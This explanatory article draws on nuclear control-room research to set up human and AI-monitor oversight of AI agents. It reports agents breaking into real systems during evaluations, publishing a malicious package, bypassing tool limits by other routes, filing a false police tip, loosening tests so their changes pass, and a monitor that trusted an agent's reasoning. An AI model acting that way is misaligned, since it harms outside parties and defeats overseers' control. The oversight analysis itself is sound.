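# Human oversight of AI agents and the evidence from nuclear control-room simulators

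## What control-room operators and overseers of AI agents do

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools and acting on files, websites or other systems. Human oversight of an agent means that a person, the overseer, is responsible for noticing and stopping its wrong actions. Agents now do long tasks on their own, and companies increasingly use other AI systems to watch them, so the overseer sees less of the work and has to act less often. Operators of nuclear power plants have done a similar job for decades. Automatic systems do much of the controlling, and a small crew watches and takes over when something goes wrong. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, researchers studied this job far more, mostly by giving people faults to deal with in simulated plants and recording what they noticed and did. The results are relevant to most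 of the choices involved in setting up oversight of AI agents, though differences between reactors and agents limit how far the lessons apply.

### The control room and its crew

About two-thirds of the commercial reactors in the United States are pressurized-water reactors. Water under high pressure carries heat from the core to a second loop, where water turns to steam and drives a turbine. The main control room holds the instruments and controls for this process. In most American plants these are still analogue, with gauges, switches and indicator lights spread across large panels, and alarm tiles that light up when a measurement leaves its normal range.

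Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues (2023) describe the control-room crew in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 1*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A reactor operator works the controls and must stay where the panels are in full view. A senior reactor operator supervises, tracks the state of the whole plant and, in an emergency, directs the others through written procedures. A minimum crew has one senior operator and two reactor operators, all licensed. When one gives an instruction, the listener repeats it back and the speaker confirms it.

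Researchers divide the crew's work into five generic tasks. *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2010) gives examples of automation that can take over part of each task. Each task also has a rough equivalent for someone overseeing an AI agent that writes software.

| Task | In the control room | Automation that does part of it | With an AI agent |
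| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring | Checking readings against what they should be | Alarm system | Following the agent's steps |
| Detection | Noticing that the plant's state has changed | Alarm system | Noticing a step that does not belong to the task |
| Situation assessment | Judging whether conditions are acceptable and, if not, finding the cause | Computerized support system for operators | Working out what the agent is doing and what it has already altered |
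| Response planning | Choosing a course of action, usually from written procedures | Computer-based procedures that recommend one | Deciding whether to correct the agent, restrict it or stop it |
| Response implementation | Operating valves and pumps and watching the result | Automatic command sequences | Halting the agent and undoing its changes |

In the experiments that Hughes and colleagues report, monitoring is a one-time check, such as confirming that a valve is open, while detection means continuously watching a gauge for a change that may come at any moment.

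A few terms recur in this research. Situation awareness is knowing what state a system is in, what that state means and what the system will do next. Workload is how much mental effort a task demands, and researchers usually measure it by asking operators to rate it. An operator is out of the loop when they have lost track of an automated process and are slow or unable to take over.

*There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant* reports that operators at two Canadian plants had developed their own strategies to make monitoring easier. Mumaw, Roth, Vicente and Burns watched and interviewed the operators during normal running. One plant had older instruments and the other had slightly more computerized ones, but much the same things made monitoring difficult at both. An abstract from the Krasnow Institute describes the study and calls it a common assumption that operators spend an ordinary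 shift quietly watching steady gauges.

### Three Mile Island from the operators' side

At 36 seconds after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a series of pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at the plant's second unit, which was running at 97 percent power. The turbine shut down automatically. With no feedwater to take heat away, the reactor's cooling water grew hotter and expanded. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as designed on top of the pressurizer, the tank that keeps the cooling water under pressure. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. The relief valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

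The two operators in the room, Edward Frederick and Craig Faust, had a panel light for that valve. The light showed only that a signal had been sent to close the valve, but the crew assumed that the valve had closed. The light was there because a relief valve had stuck open at the same unit a year earlier.

More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the accident. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the control room had no system for suppressing the unimportant ones. Faust testified, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." A shift supervisor testified that even before the accident, there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit.

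The crew's next actions made sense given how they understood the situation. Pressure in the cooling system was falling, and two emergency pumps started automatically, each able to force in large amounts of water. The water around the core was starting to boil, and the steam was pushing water up into the pressurizer. The panels displayed temperature and pressure separately, and nothing on them showed directly that the two readings together meant boiling. The operators saw the water level in the pressurizer rising, and instructors had taught them never to let the system fill up completely, because pressure then becomes hard to control. So about four and a half minutes into the accident, Frederick shut down one pump and cut the other back to a trickle.

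The crew had other clues that the relief valve was open. The drain pipe below it reached 285°F, and one emergency procedure listed 200°F as the sign of an open valve. But a small leak had kept that pipe hot for weeks, and the shift supervisor attributed the reading to leftover heat. The crew finally shut a backup valve at 6:22 a.m. By then the top of the core had been uncovered, and about 40 percent of the fuel melted before cooling was restored.

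Of the five tasks, Frederick and Faust failed mostly at situation assessment. They were watching, and they acted fast. They missed some things, including two lights showing that valves on the emergency feedwater lines were closed (a maintenance tag hung over one of the lights), but Faust found and opened the valves after eight minutes, and the delay had no significant effect on the outcome. Their serious mistake was to believe that the plant had too much water. The most prominent reading supported this belief, and they explained away the readings that did not.

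Other investigations attributed the accident to operator error. The President's Commission accepted that the accident would have been insignificant if the crew had left the emergency cooling on, but thought that blaming the operators missed the fundamental causes. Thirteen months before the accident, an engineer at the reactor's supplier had warned in writing that operators at another plant had made the same mistake, but no new instructions followed. Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1980), in *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance*, went further, concluding that the errors came from the equipment, the presentation of information, the procedures and the training, and not from deficiencies in the operators. They built a full-scale mock-up of the panels from 280 photographs and had the crew walk through their actions. A short operator standing at the front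 could not see 503 of the 1,900 displays on the vertical panels. Operators had made 800 changes to the labels. Simulator practice took up 5 percent of training time.

That conclusion is plausible, but a reconstruction of one accident cannot show how much each defect contributed. To measure that, researchers need to change one factor at a time and observe many people responding to the same fault.

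### Research simulators and what happens in them

*The evolution of the Human Systems and Simulation Laboratory* (Hall, Joe and colleagues, 2023) traces the growth of control-room simulators. Before 1979 few plants had training simulators, and those were often too general to match the control room a trainee would work in. The NRC then required one at every plant and made a simulator examination part of getting a licence. These simulators are poorly suited to research because each copies one plant and is hard to rearrange. They are also in heavy use. A 1992 survey found that plants used theirs for an average of 2,000 hours a year.

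Research simulators fill the gap, and the best known are at Halden in Norway, where an international project began work on human factors in 1967 and opened its laboratory in 1983. *Evaluation of a Basic Principles SMR Simulator* (Blackett, 2023) reports that the laboratory now has three full-scope simulators. A full-scope simulator is a working copy of a control room, driven by a model of the whole plant, so stopping one pump changes pressures and temperatures everywhere else. Idaho National Laboratory started its own facility in 2010, with large touchscreen panels that staff can rearrange to reproduce the control room of almost any American plant. The NRC began its Human Performance Test Facility in 2012, using simulator software at the University of Central Florida. That programme is still running, and *Human Performance Test Facility Volume 7* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2026)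 compares physical panels with touchscreen ones.

A Halden experiment typically puts a crew of licensed operators at the simulator while researchers in a gallery introduce faults, then watch and score the crew's response. In *Providing Operator Support During Monitoring for Unanticipated Events Through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues used licensed operators and a full-scope simulator in this way to compare two styles of display across several kinds of task.

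In the Florida experiments, Hughes and colleagues trained university students to play one reactor operator, while an experimenter played the supervisor and an actor played the other operator. The researchers cut two control panels down to the same number of items and shortened the labels. They also replaced the simulated physics with scripts that moved the gauges, because pilot tests had shown that a plant that responded to every action gave each participant a different experience. The students checked instruments, operated controls, and watched a gauge for five minutes at a time, clicking whenever it changed. Afterwards they rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and performance, while sensors tracked brain activity and heart rate. Watching the gauge required almost no action, yet it produced the highest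 workload in every session, whichever display or role the participants had.

Halden-style studies tend to be small because licensed operators are scarce. Their crews are also hard to compare, since two crews in a realistic plant can reach a good outcome by different routes. Students are plentiful, and every one of them can face an identical sequence of events. But they lack the years of knowledge needed for response planning and for situation assessment, where the crew at Three Mile Island went wrong, so Hughes and colleagues left both out. The NRC addresses these limits by using students to find error-prone conditions and then repeating the test with experienced operators.

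### AI agents and three ways of overseeing them

Someone using an AI agent gives it a goal in ordinary language, such as fixing a fault in a program. A language model chooses a step, such as opening a file or running a command. Software carries out the step and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model treats the task as finished. Nobody writes out the sequence in advance, which makes agents useful but also hard to supervise. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent may delete files without notice, leak sensitive information or make unauthorized payments.

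The most cautious arrangement, which human-factors researchers call management by consent, has a person approve each action before it happens. Anthropic states in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that its coding agent, Claude Code, requires this by default. The weakness of this arrangement is that after enough prompts, people stop paying attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues describe as approval fatigue. The programmer Simon Willison thinks automatic checks are a better solution than constant requests to click OK.

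Alternatively, the agent runs freely while a person watches and steps in when something looks wrong. This is called management by exception, and it is closest to what a reactor operator does in normal running. The overseer doesn't have to answer prompts, but may miss an important step by looking away for a minute.

An overseer may also rely on an AI monitor, a system that reads what agents do and marks cases for a person to review, instead of watching the agents directly. Each marked case is a flag, the counterpart of a control-room alarm. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes a monitor at OpenAI built on the company's GPT-5.4 Thinking model. After a session ends, the monitor goes through the agent's tool use and internal reasoning and sends the session to human reviewers if it looks suspicious. Unlike a control-room crew, which gets an alarm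 while it can still save the plant, these reviewers can only repair damage and prevent a repeat.

Organizations can combine these arrangements. For example, they can let an agent edit files freely, require approval before it deletes anything, and run a monitor over the whole record. The combination determines how much the overseer sees and how often they must act.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of why such a job is hard. A designer who regards people as unreliable automates as much as possible, leaving the operator with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary mix, and the designer may have given little thought to helping anyone do them. Broadly, the operator has to watch the automation and take over when it fails, and automation makes both harder.

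Taking over control requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator shifts a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects. An expert who has only been watching for months may have become a beginner again. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Operators also need to understand what the process is currently doing, which takes time. Bainbridge points out that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over in response to an alarm has to act without that understanding, when something is already wrong and the task requires more skill than usual.

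Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge holds that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms therefore have to do the basic monitoring, and somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault can no longer be controlled. If the designer installed the computer because it decides faster and on more information than a person can, the operator cannot check its decisions as they are made and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

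The automated plants of 1983 relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge also worried that their successors would lack that experience. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may therefore need the greatest investment in operator training.

Bainbridge's argument is a few pages long and mostly reasoning, backed by a handful of experiments. It fits Three Mile Island only in part, because that crew had never practised the combination of events they met and so had no skill to lose. Researchers still dispute how large out-of-the-loop effects are in practice. A recent response, *The ironies of human factors* (2025), argues that Bainbridge's own discipline tends to treat variation in how people work as a liability, although few of its solutions would work without that variation.

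Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents and contend that oversight wears down the abilities it depends on. Much of the support in their position paper comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and from developers' own reports. The parallel is a good reason to expect overseers of agents to lose skill, but only measurement can show how fast.

### Where plants and AI agents differ

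A control room may have thousands of displays, but the list is fixed. Engineers know the normal range of each measurement, an alarm can be a simple limit on a number, and written procedures cover the known faults. An agent's text and actions have no normal range. A command to delete a folder can be routine in one task and disastrous in another, so an AI monitor has to judge each step in context. Mitchell and colleagues note that nobody can list all the possible sequences of actions and failures in advance, which also makes a complete set of written procedures impossible.

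The pace differs too. Events in a control room mostly unfold over minutes or longer, and Hughes and colleagues contrast the hours to days of nuclear operations with the seconds or less in which pilots act. The crew at Three Mile Island had more than two hours in which they could have stopped the leak by closing one valve. For reactor faults that develop within a few seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response with no human involvement. An agent can do harm in seconds during ordinary work, and it produces steps faster than anyone can read them. However, an agent does nothing while it waits for approval, whereas the processes in a reactor continue while operators decide.

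Most control-room instruments measure the plant independently of whatever is controlling it. Much of what an overseer sees of an AI agent is written by the agent itself, including its plan, its reasoning and its final report. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which an agent's stated reasoning did not reflect what drove its actions, as well as reports that concealed failures. The closest control-room equivalent is the relief-valve light, which showed what should have happened but was taken as a measurement of what had happened. Records of the commands an agent ran, and the files themselves, are closer to an independent measurement, but they help only if someone looks at them.

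Reactor operators train for the job, pass an examination on a simulator and work in a crew whose supervisor is free to monitor the whole plant. The overseer of an AI agent is often just its user, who works alone, wants the task finished and must also judge whether each step is safe. Nobody has examined that user on the work the agent is doing. Mitchell and colleagues observe that even experts rely too much on AI when a task is slightly outside their expertise, as when an experienced developer has an agent write code in an unfamiliar programming language.

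## Listing the failures an overseer must catch and the time available

Before choosing alarms, displays or staff, whoever sets up oversight of an AI agent should list the failures the overseer has to catch. Each entry should include the harm the failure would do, whether it could be undone, the first visible sign, and the time left to act once that sign appears. These entries can later serve as test scenarios.

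The list can cover the possible harms, because those depend on what the agent can access, but it cannot cover every sequence of steps an agent might take. An agent with access to a mailbox, a payment card and a shared folder can send a message, spend money or destroy a file, whatever steps lead up to it. It makes sense to list those actions first, then ask how each could happen when it shouldn't.

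### Four kinds of failure

A classification by Gyrd Skraaning of Halden and Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto helps with the second step. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024, online 2023), they argue that researchers had defined automation failure either too narrowly, covering only breakdowns of the automatic system itself, or too broadly, including any mistaken idea a person has about the automation. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) groups the mechanisms of failure under four headings. The last column below lists questions about an AI agent for each heading.

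| Kind of failure | What happens | Questions about an AI agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elementary | The automation breaks, through a programming error, faulty hardware, lost power or a flaw in its control logic | What if the agent gets a step wrong, or stops halfway? |
| Systemic | The automation works as designed, but on bad input, outside the conditions it was designed for, against another automatic system, or while hiding a fault elsewhere | What if its instructions or data are false? What will it do when a tool refuses a request? |
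| Interaction breakdown | The design prevents people from working with the automation, for example by concealing what it is doing, changing modes unexpectedly or blocking a critical action | Could the overseer tell what the agent is doing, and stop it? |
| Human or organizational slip | People set the automation up wrongly, misunderstand it, are overloaded or tired, or follow a policy that does not suit the situation | What do the instructions leave out? Who thinks somebody else is watching? |

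Only the first three count as automation failures, so van Paassen (2024) describes the scheme as having three categories. The fourth is just as useful for an overseer's list.

Systemic failures are the easiest to leave off the list, because inspecting the automation reveals nothing wrong with it. Bainbridge gives the example of a controller that compensates for a fault until the fault is beyond control. Halden has designed simulator experiments around such cases. In one scenario, the automation does not detect that equipment has failed and keeps acting to meet its goals, which hides the failure from the operator. Operators face these scenarios one at a time, on a simulator of a small modular reactor.

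The scheme mixes causes with effects, so one event can fall under several headings. It also counts more things as failures when "the system" is defined more broadly. *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, a reply to the original paper, doubts that such a classification will directly improve understanding of how to prevent failures, but sees a use for it in identifying hazards during testing. Drawing up an overseer's list is similar to identifying hazards, so labelling each failure correctly matters little as long as it is on the list.

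### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both aircraft had a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at an angle steep enough to risk a stall.

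MCAS relied on one such sensor at a time. On both flights that sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down although the aircraft was in no danger of stalling. When the pilots brought the nose back up, MCAS waited a few seconds and pushed it down again. Skraaning describes the automation as having worked flawlessly and as designed. The failure was that it became uncontrollable when it received unreliable input.

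An interaction breakdown followed, because Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and the Lion Air crew had no reason to suspect it. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) reproduces emails between the developers and the regulator which show that Boeing meant the system to be invisible to pilots. Two switches could stop MCAS by cutting power to the motor it used. A different crew had met the same fault in the Lion Air aircraft on its previous flight, used the switches and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew, who had received instructions issued after the first crash, also used the switches, but could not then raise the nose by hand.

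A list containing only "MCAS stops working" would have left all this out. An analyst can find the missing entry by asking, for each input, what the automation would do if that input were false. An aircraft function like MCAS has a handful of inputs, while an AI agent's include its instructions, every web page and file it reads, and whatever it has been told about where it is running.

### Agents that discounted evidence of real surroundings

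In 2026 a false statement in an AI agent's instructions had an effect much like that of the faulty sensor. Anthropic was testing how well its Claude models could break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them, and four models broke into real organizations' systems.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three cases. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 outside systems ran it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application,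 then stopped after concluding that the company was real. In the fourth case, which Anthropic added on 9 September, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. This case suggests adding a question to the list about whether the agent has a way to give up.

At first Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. That would make them systemic failures, in which sound automation acts on bad input. The September assessment was harsher, and Anthropic conceded that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack, but it then concluded that its surroundings were simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

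To find out how much the false instruction mattered, Anthropic re-ran the models from points partway through the incidents with edited evidence. Stronger hints that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. So better information would probably have helped with Opus 4.7, while Mythos 5's own judgement was also at fault, which is nearer to an elementary failure. An overseer's list should include both false instructions and faulty judgement, because correcting the instructions fixes only the first.

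The fault has become less common but still occurs. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

A separate case suggests that the misconfiguration doesn't explain everything. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, ran a similar exercise with Mythos 5 and deliberately gave it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organizations.

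### Workarounds and a false police tip

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a milder group of cases, which its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts into four types. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web-fetching tool. In most of the cases, the model could not complete its task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls persistence. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

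The link-shortening case almost exactly fits one of the systemic mechanisms, in which two automatic systems work against each other. The tool enforced a limit and the agent got around it. This is hard for an overseer to catch because the agent still finishes the task, and someone who checks only the result will see a success. The entry on the list should therefore describe the earlier sign, which is a refused request followed by another route to the same data.

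The false police tip began with a gap in the model's instructions. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form, claiming to recall someone near the scene who matched "the description", although the page contained no description.

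This was both a slip by the people who wrote the instructions and a systemic failure, since the agent was doing roughly what they had asked in a place they had not considered. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

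| Case | When it happened | Who noticed, and how | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Break-ins by Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and the research model | April 2026 at the earliest | Anthropic, in a review of 141,006 test runs prompted by a similar disclosure from OpenAI | 24 July |
| Break-in by early Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Anthropic, while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator | August |
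| Mythos 5 exceeding the scope of a UK test | During AISI's testing | AISI, which ran the test | Reported 4 August |
| Workarounds | During tests and internal use | Anthropic | Disclosed 9 October |
| False police tip | 18 July | Anthropic, in its test logs | 28 September |

In the break-ins and the police case, no overseer stepped in while the agent was working. The break-in runs each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, which left plenty of time to intervene. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins. The only quick response came from PyPI's automated security systems, which removed the malicious package after about an hour.

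Searching the records later was not fully reliable either. The July review missed the Opus 4.6 case because it overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged records, but found nothing else as serious. Anthropic also checked which of its AI monitors would have caught the three main incidents. New monitors that block actions in real time caught them reliably. Another new type reads the agent's reasoning afterwards, and it missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the agent's reasoning that the surroundings were simulated. The list of failures should therefore include a separate entry for an AI monitor accepting the agent's explanation.

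### Working out whether a person has time

For each failure on the list, someone has to decide whether to rely on a person to deal with it. Nuclear engineers faced the same decision about safety systems that either an operator or a machine could start. *Collection and Analysis of Training Simulator Data* (Krois and Haas, 1985) describes the method in N660, an American draft standard. The designer starts with the time by which the safety function must be complete, then subtracts the time the equipment and the process need to respond and the time between the start of the event and the first alarm. The designer decides how far to automate based on the time left for the operator.

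For an AI agent, the calculation has two lines:

- Time available = time until harm − time for the stop or repair to take effect − time until the first flag
- Margin = time available − time the overseer needs to diagnose, decide and act

If the margin is zero or negative, a person cannot be the safeguard, and the designer has to automate the response or block the action.

The last term in the calculation, response time, is the hardest to estimate. Records of real emergencies contained few response times, so the NRC's researchers put licensed crews through simulated ones without telling them what was coming. They measured the time from the first cue to the first correct action, and used plant records to calibrate the results. The standard also allowed extra time for rare, severe events, on the reasoning that an operator would first have to get over the shock. For the overseer of an agent,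 it is safer to plan around a slow response on a bad day than an average one, since about half of all responses would take longer than the average.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of underestimating how long people take to react. Guidance for the plane was based on pilots reacting to an unexpected nose-down movement within four seconds. A congressional investigation later found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had called the outcome catastrophic.

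Suppose a coding agent issues a command to delete a live database that has no backup. The deletion takes three seconds, and an AI monitor flags it after two. The overseer needs 20 seconds to open the flag, 60 to understand it, 10 to decide and 5 to press stop.

In the second example, an agent that maintains a program gradually loosens the program's tests so that its own changes pass. No single change looks alarming, but a comparison with the original tests would reveal the drift from day 3 onwards. Someone makes that comparison every four days, so in the worst case the first sign appears on day 7. The overseer needs one day to investigate and decide, and restoring the tests takes another day. Harm comes on day 10, when the company releases the software. These figures are invented for illustration.

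| | Deleting a database | Loosening tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time until harm | 3 seconds | 10 days |
| Time for the stop or repair to take effect | Negligible | 1 day |
| Time until the first flag | 2 seconds | 7 days |
| Time available | 1 second | 2 days |
| Time the overseer needs | 95 seconds | 1 day |
| Margin | −94 seconds | +1 day |

Training and better displays might halve the 95 seconds, but that would still be far too long. The designer can instead forbid the command, or make the agent wait for approval, which removes the time limit on the overseer. Another option is to delay the harm by, for example, keeping deleted data for 30 days, which gives a person plenty of time to repair the same mistake.

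Catching the drifting tests in time depends on how often someone checks for drift. The harm occurs on day 10, the day of the release, and the overseer and the repair each need a day, so the first sign must appear by day 8. The drift becomes detectable on day 3, so the checks can be at most five days apart. With weekly checks, the first sign could appear as late as day 10.

The harm from the false police tip would have begun only when a detective acted on it, and until then someone could have withdrawn it with a phone call. It therefore wasn't a failure of the first type, although submitting the form took only an instant. Almost all of the available time passed in the 72 days before anyone at Anthropic saw the tip. Faster overseers would not have shortened that delay, but a flag on the day the tip was submitted might have.

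A positive time margin does not guarantee success. The crew at Three Mile Island had time to spare but worked from a wrong diagnosis.

### What European law requires an overseer to be able to do

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty. Article 14, as published in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must be in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

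- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- intervene, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

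The first of these abilities requires something like the list described here, since an overseer can detect anomalies only with some idea of what they would look like. The Article sets no response times, and a stop button would satisfy the wording of the last item even though it would be useless against the database deletion. The designer therefore has to calculate how much time the overseer has.

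Article 14 does not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start taking effect in August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring. AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, follows on 2 August 2028. An agent that screens job applicants would fall within the first group, but one that writes ordinary software would probably fall outside both. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, regards the amendment's changes as more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU mainly gave itself more time. By October 2026 only one of the promised standards, on quality management, had appeared, and the rest were still in development.

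## Deciding how much to automate

Some failures leave a person no time to act, but for most, designers can choose what to automate. A machine could notice the problem, diagnose it, decide what to do or make the repair, and on an ordinary day it would probably do each faster than a person. But people who hand over more of a task may get worse at catching the machine's mistakes. Many laboratory experiments support this concern, but several experiments in nuclear simulators do not, and researchers have argued for years about which to believe.

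### How an operator loses track

*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) gives the usual explanation for why operators do badly when they take over from failed automation. They have lost skill, which fades over months, and situation awareness, which can go within minutes. The paper attributes the lost awareness to slack or complacent monitoring, changes in the feedback operators get, and a shift from active to passive processing of information.

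Route planning illustrates passive processing. Someone who plans a route has to look up the distances, compare the options and predict the traffic on each, and in doing so builds a good picture of the roads. Someone who reads a route chosen by a computer can skip this work and only check whether the answer looks reasonable. If the computer then fails, they have to build that picture before making any decision, which takes time.

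Endsley and Kiris tested the idea on a navigation task. An expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules, made a varying share of the decisions and then failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and the participants' level of control strongly affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought the shift to passive processing was the most likely cause of this loss. A lighter workload is a poor explanation, because participants' workload ratings did not differ significantly with the amount of automation.

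### The lumberjack model

To compare experiments like this one, researchers need a way to rank systems by how automated they are. They usually divide a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The machine can do more or less within each stage. When choosing an action, for example, it might list options, recommend one, act unless a person objects, or simply act. A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more within a stage or also covers later stages. A program that finds faults in code is less automated than one that also writes the repair, and a program that installs the repair too is more automated still. But there is no way to rank a program that does a thorough diagnosis and never acts against one that does a crude diagnosis and acts on it.

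Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarize the model that came out of this work as "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall". In this model, a higher degree of automation improves performance and reduces workload as long as the automation works. When it fails, people who relied on more of it do worse because they have lost situation awareness.

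The same group had tested the model in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The original reports rarely gave effect sizes, so the team worked with ranks. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated, ranked them again by result, and gave tied ranks to conditions that did not differ significantly. Then they calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree:

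τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ number of pairs

This version applies when there are no ties; if there are, a correction makes the denominator smaller. The result runs from −1 to +1. Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation, and only the highest gives significantly better performance than the other two. Two of the three pairs are in the same order and one is tied on performance, so τ is 2/√6, or 0.82. The team averaged these values across experiments.

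| Measure | Experiments | Average τ | Effect of more automation in each experiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine performance on the main task | 16 | +0.51 | Better in 12, no difference in 3, worse in 1 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 | Worse in 5, little or no difference in 3, better in 1 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Lower in 5, no difference in 4, higher in 2 |
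| Workload ratings | 12 | −0.24 | Lower in 6, no difference in 4, higher in 2 |

The evidence that more automation improves routine performance is solid (p < 0.001). The evidence that it worsens performance after a breakdown is less certain (p = 0.03), and the findings on awareness and workload are borderline. One of the two experiments in which awareness rose was Endsley's own, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which tested intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep people involved.

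These averages measure how consistently the results point in one direction, not how large the harm is. A τ of −0.34 could mean that people took one second longer to recover, or ten minutes longer. The method also treats an experiment with too few participants to detect a difference as if it had found that there was none.

The most useful result for a designer concerns the point at which automation starts to harm performance after a breakdown. Six of the experiments compared automation that only helped people understand a situation with automation that also chose an action. The average τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. This fits what Endsley and Kiris proposed, and it suggests that machines should gather and analyse information while people choose what to do. The evidence is thin, though, because only two of the six experiments appear, from their individual results,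 to have measured performance after a breakdown, and two of the meta-analysis's authors had worked on both.

### Looking for the effect at Halden

The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, whose classification of automation failures appears above, wanted to know whether the model held for professionals in a realistic plant. They reanalysed four older simulator studies in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling: Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment*.

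In a 2009 Halden experiment, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50 percent of reactor power and did the basic monitoring. The operators, who had never used automation that actively controlled a whole plant, had to help when something failed. If high automation puts people out of the loop, it should have done so often in this experiment.

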